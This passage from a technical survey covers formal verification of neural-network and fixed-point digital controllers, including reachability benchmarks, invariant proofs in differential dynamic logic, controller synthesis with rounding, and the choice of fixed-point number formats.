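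The shape of the sets adds further error. If a tool stores sets as boxes aligned with the axes and the motion turns one such square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around the result has twice the square's area. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, call this wrapping error and suspect it slows their tool on vehicles that turn.

A failed analysis is inconclusive, as with loose bounds on an isolated network. A successful one covers only the cycles it computed. It would extend to all time if a computed set lay inside an earlier one, but accumulated error makes this less likely.

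### What reachability tools can prove

ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying systems with continuous physics, has a category for neural-network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round, in which four tools attempted 12 benchmarks. Some benchmarks have several controllers or starting conditions, which makes 23 problems in all. Between them, the tools settled 21 problems, proving the specification in 14 and showing that the system violates it in 7. The table gives the time in seconds that three of the tools needed for a proof.

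| Problem | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 412 | 135 | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | 1 s | not proved | 67 | 825 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33 | 3,466 | not proved |
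| Pole on a cart | 4 | 10 s | 227, smaller starting set | not proved | no result |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

CROWN-Reach took almost an hour to analyze five seconds of quadrotor flight because it had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces. A network's training can matter more than the choice of tool. The two navigation networks have the same architecture, but CORA verified the one trained on whole sets of states about 180 times faster than the one trained on single points.

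For the docking spacecraft, simulations look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes grows rapidly. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the specification, in which the permitted speed depends on the distance through a nonlinear formula. JuliaReach did prove the specification for half the range of starting velocities. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the analysis has to cover 500 cycles, and CORA completed it only with each starting range reduced to 40 per cent of its width.

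These controllers have at most about a thousand units, far fewer than the largest networks that verifiers can handle in isolation. Some of the tools also simplified the problems. In the aircraft benchmark, a pilot may respond to an instruction with any of several accelerations, but the tools fixed one rule for choosing the acceleration. The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network acts continuously instead of once per cycle. Under that assumption, the single-pendulum controller violates its specification, though the other three tools proved it safe.

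Progress from year to year has been slow. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, ran five tools on the same 12 benchmarks, and the four tools used again in 2026 settled nearly the same problems. The clearest gain was in speed, with JuliaReach's time on the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

CLIPPER, a tool that Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, extends the methods for isolated networks to the network and plant together. It represents the whole run as one graph, with a copy of the network and the plant for every cycle, and applies linear bounds and branch and bound to the entire graph. It can therefore split the problem at a state halfway through the run as well as at the start. On 12 problems from the 2025 competition, CLIPPER solved 10 and CORA solved 8. Four of the 12 have false specifications, and computing the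 reachable sets was enough to count those as solved. CLIPPER proved six of the eight true specifications but failed on the quadrotor and the docking spacecraft.

The comparison used discrete-time versions of the plants, which replace each differential equation with step-by-step updates. A proof about these versions does not cover the plants' motion between steps.

### An invariant for the whole loop

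Error cannot accumulate in an invariant proof, because the proof covers a single cycle starting from any permitted state. Two lines of algebra were enough for the robot, but cars and aircraft follow differential equations that may have no closed-form solution, and their controllers choose among several kinds of action.

Differential dynamic logic, or dL, is a formal logic for proofs about such systems. It describes the system as a program in which ordinary assignments and differential equations can follow one another. The formula [program] Q means that Q holds after every possible run of the program. The claim about the robot is then

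p ≥ 0 → [(choose any v with v ≥ 0 and p − Tv ≥ 0; follow p′ = −v for at most T seconds)*] p ≥ 0.

The star means "repeat any number of times". The first step in the brackets is the robot's control envelope. To prove the claim, an engineer supplies the invariant p ≥ 0, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X checks the induction over cycles. The result holds for every cycle time T and every starting distance, but it does not yet involve a network.

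### From the envelope to the network's specification

A method called ModelPlex turns the control part of a proved dL model into plain arithmetic. Write p and v for the values before the controller acts, and p⁺ and v⁺ for the values afterwards. For the robot, ModelPlex gives

p⁺ = p and v⁺ ≥ 0 and p − Tv⁺ ≥ 0.

If this formula is true of two states, the envelope permits the step from one to the other. Engineers first used such formulas to monitor controllers at run time. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use them before deployment, in a method called VerSAILLE. They substitute the network's output for v⁺ and require the formula in every state that satisfies the invariant:

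for every p ≥ 0, f(p) ≥ 0 and p − T·f(p) ≥ 0.

This is the condition derived by hand in the opening example. VerSAILLE derives it mechanically, and a theorem guarantees that any network satisfying it inherits the envelope's proof of safety over unlimited time. The condition no longer contains the differential equation, so a tool that verifies networks in isolation can check it.

For the small network f, branch and bound needs two cases. When p ≤ 2, the speed is p and the remaining distance is p − 0.5p = 0.5p, which is at least 0. When p ≥ 2, the speed is 2 and the remaining distance is p − 1, which is at least 1. Neither the speed nor the remaining distance is ever negative, so the robot never passes the wall, however long it runs. Interval reachability could no longer usefully bound the same robot's position after three cycles.

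If training had left the speed 0.1 metres per second too high near the wall, the network would command p + 0.1. The condition would become 0.5p − 0.05 ≥ 0, which fails for every distance below 0.1 metres, and the verifier would report that region. The violation is real, because a robot that starts 1 metre away would be 0.45, 0.175 and 0.0375 metres from the wall after the first three cycles and would hit it in the fourth.

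A safe network can also fail the check because the envelope is stricter than necessary. If the top speed is 2 metres per second, the older rule for this robot requires it to stop whenever it is within 1 metre of the wall. The network f keeps the robot moving there, so f would fail the check even though it is safe.

Realistic plants are harder to verify because they can lead to polynomial conditions, while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. A car's braking distance, for example, grows with the square of its speed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer developed a second method, Mosaic, for polynomial conditions. It encloses each curved boundary between linear pieces, sends linear queries to an existing verifier, and rechecks every apparent violation exactly. The exact check is practical because a ReLU network is a linear function in the region around any one violation. For the collision-avoidance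 specification, Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries, whereas naive splitting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance

In the cruise-control study by Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, a car approaches another driving at constant speed. The envelope always permits full braking and permits other accelerations when the gap is large enough. In 47 to 300 seconds, their tool either verified a network or listed every region where the network violates the specification. The proofs cover unlimited time, while the ARCH-COMP proof for cruise control covers five seconds from a narrow range of starting speeds. In the ARCH-COMP scenario, however, the car in front brakes suddenly, so neither result implies the other.

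The collision-avoidance networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. They are proposed neural versions of ACAS X, a system the US Federal Aviation Administration is developing. Each network receives the relative altitude of the other aircraft, the pilot's own climb rate, and the time until the two aircraft lose horizontal separation. It scores nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and the system issues the one with the highest score. The system uses a different network depending on which advisory it issued last. The aim is to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, without alerting pilots more than necessary.

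Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer checked eight networks, each with 270 ReLU units, against a dL envelope already proved for this task. They assumed that the other aircraft flies level. The two networks used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" passed, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe. Listing all the failures took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network and produced 5,259 to 49,428 separate regions of unsafe inputs.

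In one of these failures, the pilot is climbing on the system's advice when the network switches the advisory to a descent of at least 1,500 feet per minute. A near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. It was avoidable, because the encounter began in a state where the envelope still allowed a safe advisory.

The two passes cover only limited conditions. The check left out "clear of conflict" advisories, and a partial search found failures in both networks when the other aircraft could climb or descend. ARCH-COMP, which uses smaller networks for the same task, also found violations in five of its eight scenarios.

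Good test results do not rule out such failures. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer trained a network to steer an airship through wind, and it performed very well on average. Their verification showed that it was unsafe in large parts of the state space, because of gusts too unlikely to appear in ordinary testing.

### Invariants from a proof assistant or a second network

An invariant does not have to come from dL. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, studied a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. Let c be the current concentration, C the highest safe one, and r the peak rise in concentration per unit of dose. The network has to satisfy

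c + r·f(c) ≤ C.

As in the robot example, the present state plus the worst effect of one dose must stay within the limit. Sirman and colleagues proved in Rocq, a general-purpose proof assistant, that this condition keeps the drug concentration safe for any number of doses, as long as each dose has peaked before the next one. The network verifier Marabou then checked the network against this condition. The patient's absorption and elimination rates are parameters of the proof, so a new patient requires repeating the network check but not the proof.

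The case study has gaps that a pump manufacturer would have to close. The Rocq proof takes Marabou's answer as an unchecked axiom. The model treats the body as a single well-mixed volume, and nobody has evaluated whether the network doses well. Close to the limit, the property Marabou checks only requires the dose to be below a small threshold. The proof treats doses below that threshold as zero, so the theorem does not cover a pump that actually delivers them.

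A third way is to train a second network to represent the invariant. A barrier function is negative or zero on the starting states and positive on the unsafe ones, and the system can never change it from negative or zero to positive. A Lyapunov function decreases along every path towards a resting point, so the system can never reach a state where the function is higher than its current value. For the robot with network f, −p is a barrier function and p is a Lyapunov function, because each cycle lowers p without making it negative. For complicated plants nobody can guess such a function, so engineers learn one from data and use a verifier to confirm that it has the required properties everywhere.

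Confirmation is the hard part because exact checks are difficult to scale to many state variables and deep networks, as Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026) note in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*. They train a controller together with a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance in which any two paths of the system move closer together. A tube around one safe path is then an invariant. They obtain formal guarantees for the controller and metric from standard network bounds and interval analysis, which require less computation than an exact search.

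*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes similar uses of bound propagation for barrier and Lyapunov functions. As recently as 2024, according to Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, the only certificates anyone had verified in continuous time were for single-layer linear controllers.

### Horizon, plant and human effort

Reachability handles complicated plants best. Two tools used it to verify five seconds of flight for a quadrotor with 12 state variables, without requiring anyone to understand why the controller works. The invariant proofs for the drug, the car and the aircraft involve one, two and three physical quantities respectively, but they hold for as long as the system runs. An invariant suits a valve or a pump much better than a five-second horizon does, because these devices have few state variables and may run for years.

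The two methods also require different manual work. A reachability tool needs the plant equations, a starting set and some tuning. CORA's developers adjusted its parameters for every benchmark and wrote a separate algorithm for the aircraft. For an invariant proof, someone has to find the envelope and the invariant, and Sirman and colleagues warn that this effort will put off industrial users unless they have a safety-critical property to verify. After retraining the network, however, an engineer can reuse that work and repeat only the check on the network, while a reachability analysis has to start again from the first cycle.

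Software can do part of the search for an envelope. *CESAR* (2023) starts from a model with blanks for the safety conditions and computes formulas to fill them. In its example of a train that must stop before a given point, the train may always brake but may accelerate only when enough distance remains. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) asks a language model for a simple safe strategy and its assumptions, which a later step translates into formal constraints. Even so, the theorem-proving category of the 2026 competition, which EasyChair's *ARCH26* summarises, tests provers in three modes: without help, with hints from a person, and with a complete script.

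All these methods analyse the idealised network, and Teuber, Lohar and Beckert point out that VerSAILLE's guarantee depends on this. The robot's envelope leaves no margin for rounding error at the wall. Suppose rounding adds 0.0000001 metres per second to every speed that f commands. A robot that starts 1 metre from the wall is still about a millimetre short of it after five seconds, so a five-second reachability result still holds. Within 12 seconds the robot has passed the wall's position, so the theorem for unlimited time is false. An overshoot of a ten-millionth of a metre is harmless, but the smallest increment in a fixed-point format with 8 fractional bits is about 39,000 times as large.

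## Synthesising digital controllers with rounding in the specification

An engineer who finds that rounding breaks a proof can change the controller and verify it again. Alternatively, the engineer can write the device's arithmetic into the specification and have a program search for a controller that satisfies it. Researchers developed this method for linear controllers, which multiply each measurement by a fixed number, called a gain, and add the results. Linear controllers are far simpler than neural networks, but they run in the same rounded arithmetic, and a controller with a single gain is small enough to check by hand.

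### One gain in fixed point

Let x be the distance of a system from where it should be, and suppose that x grows by half in every cycle if nothing intervenes. The controller adds a correction u:

x(k+1) = 1.5x(k) + u(k), with u(k) = −K·x(k).

Here k counts the cycles and K is the gain. Together the two equations give x(k+1) = (1.5 − K)·x(k), so the state shrinks towards zero whenever the factor 1.5 − K lies between −1 and 1. Control engineers call such a loop asymptotically stable. A designer might choose K = 0.6, which gives a factor of 0.9. The device, however, has to store 0.6 in fixed point, and truncation changes it:

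| Fractional bits | Stored gain | Factor per cycle | x after 10 cycles, from x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.5977 | 0.9023 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | 0.9375 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 57.7 |

The loop is no longer asymptotically stable with three fractional bits, because a disturbance never dies away. With no fractional bits, the controller has no effect and the state diverges.

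### A stable loop that never reaches zero

Four bits look sufficient, since 0.9375 is below 1. But the table only truncates the gain, and the device also truncates the measurement x and the product K·x. Truncating x to four bits loses less than 0.0625, which contributes less than 0.0352 after multiplication by the gain. Truncating the product loses less than another 0.0625. The loop on the device is therefore

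x(k+1) = 0.9375x(k) + e(k), with |e(k)| < 0.0977.

Each error shrinks by a factor of 0.9375 in every later cycle, so the errors add up to at most 1/(1 − 0.9375) = 16 times the largest one, or 1.5625. This is the standard bound on where the state settles. If the requirement is |x| ≤ 1, the bound is too loose to prove it, so the controller has passed the stability test but has not been shown to be safe.

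Tracing the device's exact arithmetic settles whether the requirement holds. The controller receives only multiples of 0.0625, so its correction is constant between consecutive multiples, and the range from 0 to 1 splits into 17 cases. In the worst case, x lies between 0.9375 and 1. The device stores 0.9375 and truncates the product 0.527 to 0.5, so the next state is 1.5x − 0.5, which is less than 1. The other cases also end between 0 and 1, and negative states mirror the positive ones if the device truncates towards zero. The interval from −1 to 1 is therefore an invariant, and the requirement always holds.

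On the device, the loop gets stuck at every multiple of 0.125 up to 0.875, because truncating the product of gain and state there cancels exactly what the fourth bit added to the gain. At x = 0.5, for example, the product is 0.28125, the device truncates it to 0.25, and the next state is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 again. A state that starts at 1 never falls below 0.875, whereas in real arithmetic it would be under 0.5 after 11 cycles.

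Other control loops with rounding settle into a repeating oscillation around the target, called a limit cycle. *Quantifying Control Performance Loss for a Least Significant Bits Authentication Scheme* (2026) measures the performance of a fixed-point controller by the size of an ellipsoid that encloses these cycles.

### Searching with counterexamples

Counterexample-guided synthesis chooses K automatically. One program proposes a controller that works on a short list of test cases. A second program searches for a case where that controller fails. If it finds one, it adds the case to the list and the first program tries again. A fixed-point format contains only finitely many gains, so in principle the search ends, either by finding a controller or by concluding that the format contains none.

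The scalar plant illustrates one round of this. Suppose the state starts anywhere in |x| ≤ 0.5 and must stay there, again with four fractional bits. The first candidate gain is 0.5625. The checker returns the starting state 0.48, which the device stores as 0.4375. The device rounds the product, 0.246, down to 0.1875, so the next state is 0.72 − 0.1875 = 0.5325, which is outside the limit. The next storable gain is 0.625. It takes 0.48 to 0.47, and checking all nine cases between 0 and 0.5 shows that no state leaves the range.

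The same nine cases, with every number doubled, prove that a gain of 0.625 keeps |x| ≤ 1 on a device with only three fractional bits. Searching the gains that the device can store finds this value, whereas truncating the ideal gain gives 0.5, which had made three bits look too few.

The checking half of this loop came first. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking of Fixed-Point Digital Controllers* (2014) expressed a given controller as a C program and used bounded model checking, which unrolls the program's loops into a formula for a solver. Stability checks were relatively fast, but overflow and limit-cycle checks took much longer on high-order controllers. The tool DSVerifier packages such checks. According to *Verifying Digital Systems with MATLAB* (2017), its overflow and limit-cycle results cover only the number of cycles it unrolls. Bessa, Ismail and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Non-Fragile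 Stability Verification of Digital Control Systems with Uncertainty*, used DSVerifier to check stability for a range of plants at once.

In *Sound and Automated Synthesis of Digital Stabilizing Controllers for Continuous Plants*, Abate, Bessa and colleagues (2016) built the search around that checker in a tool called DSSynth, which guaranteed only stability. The plant's coefficients could vary within given ranges, and a counterexample was a particular plant that the proposed controller failed to stabilise.

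### From stability to safety

In 2017 the same group extended DSSynth to safety. Abate, Bessa and colleagues, in *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers for State-Space Physical Plants*, describe a plant with n state variables by

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k), with u(k) = −K·x(k),

where x is now a list of n numbers, A and B are matrices, and K holds one gain per state variable for each input. The specification gives a lower and an upper limit for every state variable, and a smaller box of states in which the system may start.

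In real arithmetic, the closed loop multiplies the state by the matrix A − BK in each cycle. The loop is stable if every eigenvalue of A − BK has absolute value below 1, the same condition that applied to the single factor in the scalar case. Computing eigenvalues inside a solver is awkward, so DSSynth uses Jury's criterion, a set of inequalities on the coefficients of the matrix's characteristic polynomial. With two state variables, the polynomial has the form z² + az + b, and the inequalities are 1 + a + b > 0, 1 − a + b > 0 and b < 1.

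Stability serves only to narrow the search, because a stable loop can leave the safe box on its way to the origin. The basic version of the method then works in four stages:

1. A solver picks gains that the controller can store, that pass Jury's criterion, and that keep the listed starting states safe for k cycles.
2. The model checker CBMC runs the candidate for k cycles from every corner of the starting box. A corner that leads outside the limits goes back to the first stage as a counterexample.
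3. Interval arithmetic repeats the calculation to allow for rounding in the verifier's own model of the plant. If the candidate fails here, the search restarts with a more precise plant model.
4. A final check determines whether k cycles were enough to cover all later ones. If not, the tool increases k.

The gain K has no rounding error in this scheme because the solver chooses only among values that can be stored exactly. The remaining errors come from converting each measurement to a digital number, rounding in the multiplication K·x, and converting the result back to a physical signal. The specification also limits u, because real actuators saturate.

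The corner check relies on a theorem that requires exact linearity. If a starting state is a weighted average of the corners, its path in a linear loop is the same weighted average of the corners' paths, so it cannot leave a box that contains them. Rounding makes the loop nonlinear, so this argument fails. With the gain 0.5625 and the limit |x| ≤ 0.5, both corners of the scalar example are resting points, so a corner check would accept the gain, even though the interior state 0.48 exceeds the limit in one cycle. DSSynth's later benchmarks allow the state three times the starting range, which leaves much more room for such excursions but does not make the general theorem apply to the rounded controller.

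### Covering every later cycle

The completeness threshold is the number of cycles after which no new violation can occur. If the closed loop has complex eigenvalues, its state spirals around the origin and is closer to it after each full turn. A loop that turns by 30 degrees per cycle therefore has a threshold of 12. The slowest rotation sets the threshold, and the slower it is, the more cycles must be unrolled.

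Real eigenvalues produce no rotation, and for them *Automated formal synthesis of provably safe digital controllers for continuous plants* (Abate, Bessa and colleagues, 2019) sets the threshold to zero. That is too low for some loops. The closed-loop matrix with rows (0.5, 3) and (0, 0.4) has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4, so it is stable, but it moves the state (0.5, 0.5) to (1.75, 0.2) in a single cycle. The 2019 benchmarks start within ±0.5 and set the limit at ±1.5, so this loop would violate their specification at the first step. A tool that unrolls a few cycles anyway would catch the violation. Abate, Bessa and colleagues also checked the 2017 controllers separately in MATLAB and confirmed their stability and safety (*DSSynth*).

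The second version of the method needs no threshold because it uses abstract acceleration, which computes one set containing the states of all cycles. After k cycles, the state is the k-th power of A − BK applied to the starting state, plus the accumulated errors. In the scalar example, every power of 0.9375 lies between 0 and 1 and the accumulated error never exceeds 1.5625, so the tool can bound the state over an unlimited run without simulating any cycles. If the resulting set extends outside the safe box, the tool refines it around the cycle that caused the violation. If that does not help, the tool uses the failure to constrain the eigenvalues of the next candidate.

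Acceleration treats rounding as noise that can take any value in its range, which avoids the problem with corners. But it also discards the pattern in the rounding errors, and the proof that |x| ≤ 1 for the gain 0.5625 depended on that pattern. A search that uses these bounds has to reject that controller and look for one with a larger margin.

### Run times

Abate and colleagues tried both versions on ten plants with one to four state variables, taken from control textbooks and papers. The controller's format had 8 integer and 8 fractional bits. The times are in seconds.

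| Plant | Unrolling | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6.88 | 0.24 |
| DC motor | 8.10 | 5.38 |
| Helicopter | no solution | 2.12 |
| Inverted pendulum | 7.81 | 0.39 |
| Magnetic pointer | no solution | 132.85 |
| Magnetic suspension | 8.73 | 7.85 |
| Pendulum | 9.01 | 1.15 |
| Car suspension | 49.41 | no solution |
| Tape drive | 9.18 | no solution |
| Satellite | 8.98 | no solution |

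These figures come from a manuscript in which Abate and colleagues give the median run time for the whole set as 7.9 seconds. The published version, *Automated Formal Synthesis of Digital Controllers* (2017), repeats that number in its introduction but gives 9.4 seconds in its results. Both papers report that acceleration reduced the median run time by a factor of seven. This matches the table for the five plants solved both with and without acceleration, where the median is 1.15 seconds with it and 8.10 seconds without. For each of the other five plants, only one of the two methods found a controller, so an engineer would want to run both.

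The earlier search for stability alone took longer, with a median of 48 seconds and a few runs of three or four hours. It solved 20 of 23 problems. Some of the problems had uncertain plants, which made the search much harder. For one satellite model, the counterexample loop failed to finish in eight hours, while a single large query covering all the plants at once took 69 minutes.

In 2019 Abate and colleagues added floating-point controllers to the unrolling version and reported results for 19 plants with up to five state variables. The median synthesis time was 15.7 seconds in fixed point and 17.8 seconds in 16-bit floating point. The fixed-point mean was 225 seconds, because three plants took 18 or 19 minutes each. Fixed-point synthesis failed on two plants (a steam drum and the five-variable model of an electrical machine), but floating-point synthesis succeeded on both. The list includes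 only plants solved in at least one format, so it does not give a success rate. Other plants timed out or may have had no safe controller in the chosen format.

### Beyond small linear plants

The safety guarantee applies to a linear plant with known A and B. The controller must measure every state variable, but many real devices measure one or two and estimate the rest. Like CLIPPER's discrete-time proofs, the guarantee does not cover motion between time steps.

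Later work has changed the search or the specification but kept the plant linear. *Formal Synthesis of Non-fragile State-Feedback Digital Controllers Considering Performance Requirements* (Cavalcante, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) uses a genetic algorithm to propose the gains, then uses DSVerifier to check the rounded gains against limits on overshoot and settling time. These limits address the weakness of the scalar controller above, which is safe but hardly moves the state.

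Other recent methods do not use a counterexample loop. *Data-driven control of linear systems using quantized data* (2026) computes stabilising gains for a linear plant with unknown matrices, using rounded recordings of its states. *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026) lets one controller alternate between 16-bit and 32-bit floating point to save computation. It bounds the rounding error of one controller execution, assuming exact inputs, at 0.146 for 16-bit and 0.0000174 for 32-bit.

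For nonlinear plants, Abate and colleagues cite Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan, who used counterexample-guided synthesis on plants described by polynomial equations. The resulting controllers switch among a finite set of actions instead of computing K·x, so the rounding problem in this section does not arise in the same form.

DSSynth relies on Jury's criterion, the corner theorem, the completeness threshold and abstract acceleration, which all require the closed loop to be a single matrix. A neural controller computes much more than K·x, so its closed loop does not have this form. The search itself does not need a single matrix. It could check a rounded network one cycle at a time against a safety condition taken from an invariant, such as the one for the robot and the wall. Size is the harder obstacle, because the solver chose at most a handful of gains in the DSSynth benchmarks, while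 even an ACAS Xu network has thousands of parameters.

DSSynth also requires the user to choose the controller's integer and fractional bits in advance, and the user cannot tell from a failed search whether one more bit would have been enough. *SWATI* (2013) automates that choice for numerical programs by searching for the word lengths that use the fewest resources while keeping a fixed-point version accurate enough. It relies on systematic testing, so its accuracy claim is weaker than a proof.

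## Choosing a fixed-point format within a proven safety margin

DSSynth takes the number format as given and searches for the gains. For a neural controller, training has already fixed thousands of weights, so the search is for the format instead. An engineer first proves that the closed loop stays safe even if every output of the idealised network is wrong by up to some bound δ. A separate tool then generates fixed-point code and proves that its rounding error never exceeds δ. The safety proof can use real arithmetic, and the tool that chooses the format needs no model of the plant.

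Teuber, Lohar and Beckert did this for proofs over unlimited time. They started from VerSAILLE, which checks a network against a proved control envelope, and found that some proved envelopes leave no room for any δ.

### A robot that cannot reverse

At the wall, the robot's envelope permits only a speed of exactly zero, so any positive error carries the robot into the wall.

Stopping earlier does not solve the problem. Suppose the robot tries to stop 10 centimetres short of the wall, but its actual speed can be 1 centimetre per second too high. In the worst case, it keeps moving forward at that speed and touches the wall after ten seconds. It can only move towards the wall, so it cannot recover the lost distance. This worst case is pessimistic about rounding, since many devices would compute a speed of exactly zero and stay stopped, but the proof has to cover every sequence of errors up to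 δ.

Teuber and colleagues therefore change the model to let the robot reverse. The new envelope permits any speed v between −V and V with p − Tv ≥ 0, where a negative speed moves the robot away from the wall. At the wall, the controller can now command −δ. The actual speed then lies between −2δ and 0, so the robot does not move forward, and it respects its speed limit as long as δ ≤ V/2. If there is a second wall behind the robot, at a distance W from the first, W must be at least 2δT, because an error can shift the robot by up to δT in either direction during a cycle.

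### A game against the errors

Teuber and colleagues describe the general problem as a game between two players, using an extension of dL called differential game logic. The logic names the players Demon and Angel. Here Demon is the controller and tries to keep the system safe, while Angel controls the errors and the surroundings. In each control cycle, Angel may first falsify the sensor reading within a given limit. Demon then picks an action that the envelope permits. Angel adds an error of at most δ to that action and decides how the surroundings behave until the next cycle. An envelope is robust if Demon has a strategy that keeps the system safe whatever Angel does.

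For the robot with accurate sensors, it is enough to prove this condition:

for every p ≥ 0 there is a v such that, for every ε from −δ to δ, the envelope permits v + ε.

An actual controller has no free choice of v, because its network has already made the choice. The condition for a safe implementation is therefore

for every p ≥ 0 and every ε from −δ to δ, the envelope permits f(p) + ε.

If the envelope is robust, some controller can cope with the errors, but the trained network may not. No network can pass if the envelope is not robust, so robustness is worth checking first. Otherwise, a failed check on the network could be due to either the network or the envelope.

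Both conditions involve only real numbers, so existing tools can decide them. A network verifier can treat ε as one more input with a known range. The envelope check can still raise false alarms because it covers every state the invariant allows, including states the system may never reach. A stronger invariant might rule those out.

### What the margin buys

To demonstrate the method, Teuber and colleagues use a formula in place of a network:

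f(p) = M − 100/(p + 10).

The cycle time is T = 1 second. With M = 10, the commanded speed at the wall is zero, which is safe in exact real arithmetic but leaves no room for error. With M = 9.5, the commanded speed at the wall is 0.5 metres per second away from it, so without errors the robot would come to rest about 53 centimetres short of the wall.

If the sensor can misread p by up to 0.25 metres and the speed can be off by up to δ = 0.25 metres per second, the worst case is that the robot is at the wall and the sensor reports 0.25 metres. The formula then gives a speed of −0.256 metres per second, and the output error raises it to −0.006. The robot still does not move forward, but almost none of the margin is left. KeYmaera X confirmed the condition for every distance from 0 to 100 metres.

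Teuber and colleagues then passed the formula to Daisy, a program that chooses number formats. They compiled the resulting code for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits a designer can configure after manufacture. A version with 32 bits for every number had a worst-case rounding error of 0.00000537 and took 68 clock cycles. The safety proof allows an error of 0.25, about 47,000 times as large. With that limit, Daisy produced a version that uses at most 17 bits per number and takes 30 cycles.

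That version uses the whole allowance for rounding. If the motor's speed is also off by 0.1, only 0.15 remains for rounding, and the engineer has to give Daisy 0.15 instead.

### How a tuner assigns bits

On an FPGA, each operation can have its own number of integer and fractional bits. Mixed-precision tuning is the search for a combination of these bit widths that uses few hardware resources, avoids overflow and meets an error bound.

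Daisy raises the precision of all variables together until its error analysis, which uses interval arithmetic or a refinement of it, confirms the bound. It then tries to remove bits. If lowering the precision of a whole list of variables breaks the bound, it splits the list in half and tries each half separately, as *Sound Mixed-Precision Optimization with Rewriting* (2017) describes. Every attempt repeats the error analysis, so the search becomes slow when each weight of a network is a separate variable.

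Lohar, Jeangoudoux and colleagues (2023), in *Sound Mixed Fixed-Point Quantization of Neural Networks*, replace the trials with one optimisation problem in a tool called Aster. Their example is a small network whose inputs x₁ and x₂ lie within ±10 and ±5:

h₁ = ReLU(0.1x₁ + 0.2x₂ + 1)

h₂ = ReLU(0.2x₁ + 0.15x₂ + 2)

y = 0.1h₁ + 0.2h₂ + 0.5

The output may be off by at most 0.1, and the inputs are exact. Interval arithmetic determines how many integer bits are needed. The weighted sums in the hidden layer stay within ±2.75, which requires 2 integer bits and a sign bit. Adding the constants raises the largest value to 4.75, which requires 3 integer bits and a sign bit.

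For the fractional bits, suppose the device keeps a bits after the weighted sum in the hidden layer and b bits after adding the constant. In the output layer it keeps c and d bits at the same two points. Truncating to a bits loses less than 2^−a. The output layer multiplies any error from the hidden layer by at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, so the requirement is

0.3·(2^−a + 2^−b) + 2^−c + 2^−d ≤ 0.1.

(The published example has 0.35 instead of 0.3. That is the corresponding sum for the first layer's weights, and it makes the requirement slightly stricter.)

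If all four numbers are equal, they have to be 5, and the error is at most 0.081. To find a combination with a lower estimated bit count across all operations, Aster turns the requirement into a mixed-integer linear program, with a 0-or-1 variable for each permitted number of bits. Multiplications account for most of the count. With 8-bit weights and at least 4 fractional bits everywhere, the best solution is a = 4, b = 5, c = 4 and d = 7, where the extra bits in the additions allow coarser multiplications. The error bound rises to 0.098, and the estimated bit count falls by 17 per cent.

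Aster adds a few more fractional bits inside each weighted sum so that the partial sums do not lose accuracy. A sum of 100 products needs 8 extra bits. Partial sums may overflow, because the integers wrap around and the final result is still correct if it fits.

At 32 bits, the fixed-point rounding errors are around 10^−9, which is smaller than the constraint violations of up to 10^−6 that the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi accept. Lohar and colleagues therefore chose the solver SCIP, which they could set to a tolerance of 10^−15.

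On a car controller with 500 hidden units and an error bound of 0.001, Aster took under 50 seconds and produced code that ran in 27 clock cycles, while Daisy took more than 2.7 hours and produced code that ran in 178 cycles. Aster found formats for 15 of 18 controllers at that bound. Lohar and colleagues ran Daisy on those 15, and it found formats for 9. Aster failed on two deep cruise controllers and a collision-avoidance network because the computed ranges of intermediate values reached about 10^9, which takes 30 integer bits. Narrowing one input of the collision-avoidance network from [−133, −129] to [−130, −129] let Aster find a format in 16 seconds.

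A designer can also address such ranges during training. *Lyapunov-Guided Training for Hardware-Safe Neural Networks Under Fixed-Point Arithmetic* (2026) proposes forcing a network's internal state back into a bounded set, away from values that could overflow.

### Cruise control and collision avoidance in fixed point

Teuber and colleagues applied the full method to four networks. Two are cruise controllers, one that outputs an acceleration and one that chooses among braking, coasting and accelerating. The other two are the collision-avoidance networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend", which had already passed the check in real arithmetic.

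The envelope from the earlier cruise-control study turned out not to be robust. It lets the car approach as long as full braking would still prevent a crash, and it assumes the brakes deliver exactly the specified deceleration. Suppose the car is closing at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 10 metres to stop closing, so the envelope accepts a gap of 10 metres. If the brakes deliver only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 12.5 metres and hits the car in front. The earlier theorem remains true of exact real-valued control, but it does not apply to any device whose output has an error. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope, proved the new version safe and robust, and verified the earlier study's network against it for acceleration errors of up to δ = 1.0.

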